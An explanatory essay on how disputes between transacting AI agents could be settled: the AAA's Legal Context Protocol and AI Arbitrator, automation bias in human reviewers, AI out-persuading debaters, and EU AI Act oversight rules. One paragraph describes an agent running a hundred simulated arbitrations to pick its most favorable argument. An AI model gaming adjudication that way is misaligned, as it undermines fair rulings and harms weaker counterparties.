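Anyone ruling on a dispute must first know what the parties agreed. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) runs private proceedings in which parties accept an arbitrator's binding ruling instead of going to court. In a paper summarised in the association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, AAA president Bridget McCormack and law professor David Hoffman argue that courts will otherwise have to settle agents' disputes with rules not designed for them, at high cost and with unpredictable results. The association has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the lack of records showing what agents agreed is a real problem.

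In June 2026 it launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard that it looks after together with Integra Ledger. As the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains, the standard lets agents find the terms of a deal and prove them later. For the dataset order, it would work like this:

1. The seller publishes its terms and quotes their hash. The terms can name the governing law and the way to settle disputes.
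2. The buyer's agent downloads the terms, calculates the hash itself and compares the two.
3. If the hashes match and the terms are acceptable, the agent pays, and the payment record includes the hash.
4. Each firm keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either one can recalculate the hash to show which text applied.

A sample file in draft documentation for the Legal Context Protocol lists the AAA's commercial rules, New York and an email address for disputes. The example buyer's policy requires a route for complaints, so its agent could reject a seller that offers none.

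The protocol creates an audit trail but does not block any action, so a payment goes through even if the agent never read the terms. It also does not make a contract enforceable. A matching hash would settle which version of the contract the two dataset firms signed, but it would not help them decide whether an erased record counts as a missing value.

### An AI drafts and a person signs

For that decision, the firms could use the association's AI Arbitrator. It began in November 2025 with construction disputes and now also takes commercial ones, as long as there are two parties, both agree to use it, and the case rests on documents alone. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes where people check its work:

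| Stage | What the AI does | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal sources | The parties, who confirm or correct the summaries |
| Overview | Describes the positions and key issues and writes a timeline | The parties, whose comments go to the arbitrator |
| Analysis | Summarises and then analyses the key issues | The human arbitrator |
| Award | Drafts a ruling | The human arbitrator, who revises and issues it |

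The parties therefore check the facts, but they never see the analysis or the draft ruling. If the AI misreads "no missing values" at the third stage, only the arbitrator can catch it before the ruling becomes final.

The association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but these are its own early figures from simple construction cases. Even with these savings, arbitration would still be too expensive for some small orders. A sensible buyer wouldn't spend more than $1,000 to recover $1,000, so even a 45% saving helps only if the ordinary procedure would have cost less than about $1,800.

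The American Arbitration Association also offers a tool that lets one party simulate a decision on its own. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* presents this as a way to assess a case and prepare for settlement. An agent could also use the tool to test a hundred versions of its argument and submit the one that gets the most favorable simulated decision. A limit on the number of simulations per dispute would make this harder.

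### Does the reviewer really decide?

A signature doesn't prove that the person who signed made the decision. In a Canadian case, a housing provider and its association claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because they had missed a 90-day deadline. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec set his ruling aside because an AI system had invented the cases and scholarly works central to his reasoning. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports the court's finding that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power".

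The court did not object to AI assistance as such. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the arbitrator's ruling could have stood if he had verified his sources, or if the invented ones had been unimportant. This one case shows that a professional with full authority and over a million dollars at stake can skip a check that takes minutes, though it can't show how often arbitrators rely on AI too heavily. A program could block the arbitrator from signing until it has confirmed that every cited source exists.

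Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The harm it does depends on how often the human would have caught something the AI missed. Suppose an AI finds 80% of breaches, and a reviewer working alone would find half of the rest. Together they find 90%. If she accepts half of the AI's passes without looking, they find 85%, and if she accepts all of them, they find 80%. Her usefulness depends on how many breaches she finds among the contracts the AI has passed, so a good record of agreement with the AI is no evidence that she is useful.

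A reviewer who has to approve every contract has little chance to stay alert. At five minutes each, she reads 96 contracts in an eight-hour day. If 1% are bad, she sees about one bad contract a day, and approving is correct about 99% of the time. An operator can measure how many bad contracts reviewers catch by planting some with known faults. If reviewers catch 25 out of 50 planted faults, their true detection rate is probably between 36% and 64%. A cautious operator would assume 36% and audit 28% of contracts instead of 20% to catch the same share of bad ones.

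Even attentive people disagree about unclear cases, as the human reviewers in Awuni and colleagues' study often did. Two engineers may disagree about whether a file is "cleaned", so an operator should measure detection separately for clear breaches and matters of judgement.

### When the agents argue better than people

A human who rules on a dispute will also hear from agents that are very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had members of the public rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared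 with a chat about something else, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Practice did little to help. After 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, it still led by 4.1 points. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The lead disappeared only when the researchers held the AI to human length and speed. The difference between the AI and the coached debaters was then zero, give or take 1.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster.

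The obvious remedy for a hearing between agents is a strict word limit and a fixed number of replies. A limit would also let the arbitrator check each factual claim, which she can't do if claims arrive faster than she can read them. The agents would still be persuasive, since even the slowed-down AI matched some of the best debaters in the world. A short form with fixed fields would restrict the agents more and also guard against an AI judge's biases.

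An arbitrator ruling on a contract should be harder to persuade than the people in these conversations. Arbitrators hear both sides, have a file to check and must give reasons, while the people in the experiment heard one side of a political question and had no duty to get it right. The AI's lead was also slightly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). But hearing both sides protects the arbitrator only if the two agents are about equally good. A small supplier with a cheap agent could lose to a large customer with an expensive one even when the supplier is right. The experiments also took place entirely in text, as documents-only arbitration does.

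### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal definition of adequate human oversight, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
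- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar means, so that it halts in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two competent people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

A safe state is harder to define for contracts than for machines. If an overseer stops a mediator after the seller has delivered but before the buyer has paid, the stop harms the seller. The system would have to refuse new contracts while it completed or froze existing ones.

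Article 14 probably doesn't apply to an ordinary purchasing agent, because buying datasets is not among the Act's high-risk uses. However, one high-risk category covers courts and alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration. In the examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a system that drafts decisions is high-risk because it is so close to the final judgment, while one that only arranges the evidence into a timeline is not. An AI that drafts arbitration rulings in the EU would therefore need the oversight Article 14 describes. Having a person sign the ruling does not exempt it, because human oversight is a duty for high-risk systems and does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, according to datenrecht.ch's report on the Commission's draft guidelines. It is less clear whether the category includes a judge model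 that only releases an escrow payment.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for concentrating on the companies that provide AI systems, which leaves it poorly equipped to deal with over-reliance caused by design and working conditions. Their criticism also applies to the arbitration case. An arbitrator who knows all about automation bias may still give way to it if the software shows her a finished ruling and she has 20 minutes to sign it. She would be more independent if she had to record her own view of each key issue before seeing the draft.

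None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including dispute resolution, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private AI arbitrator that enters the European market before December 2027 could therefore operate for years without meeting Article 14.
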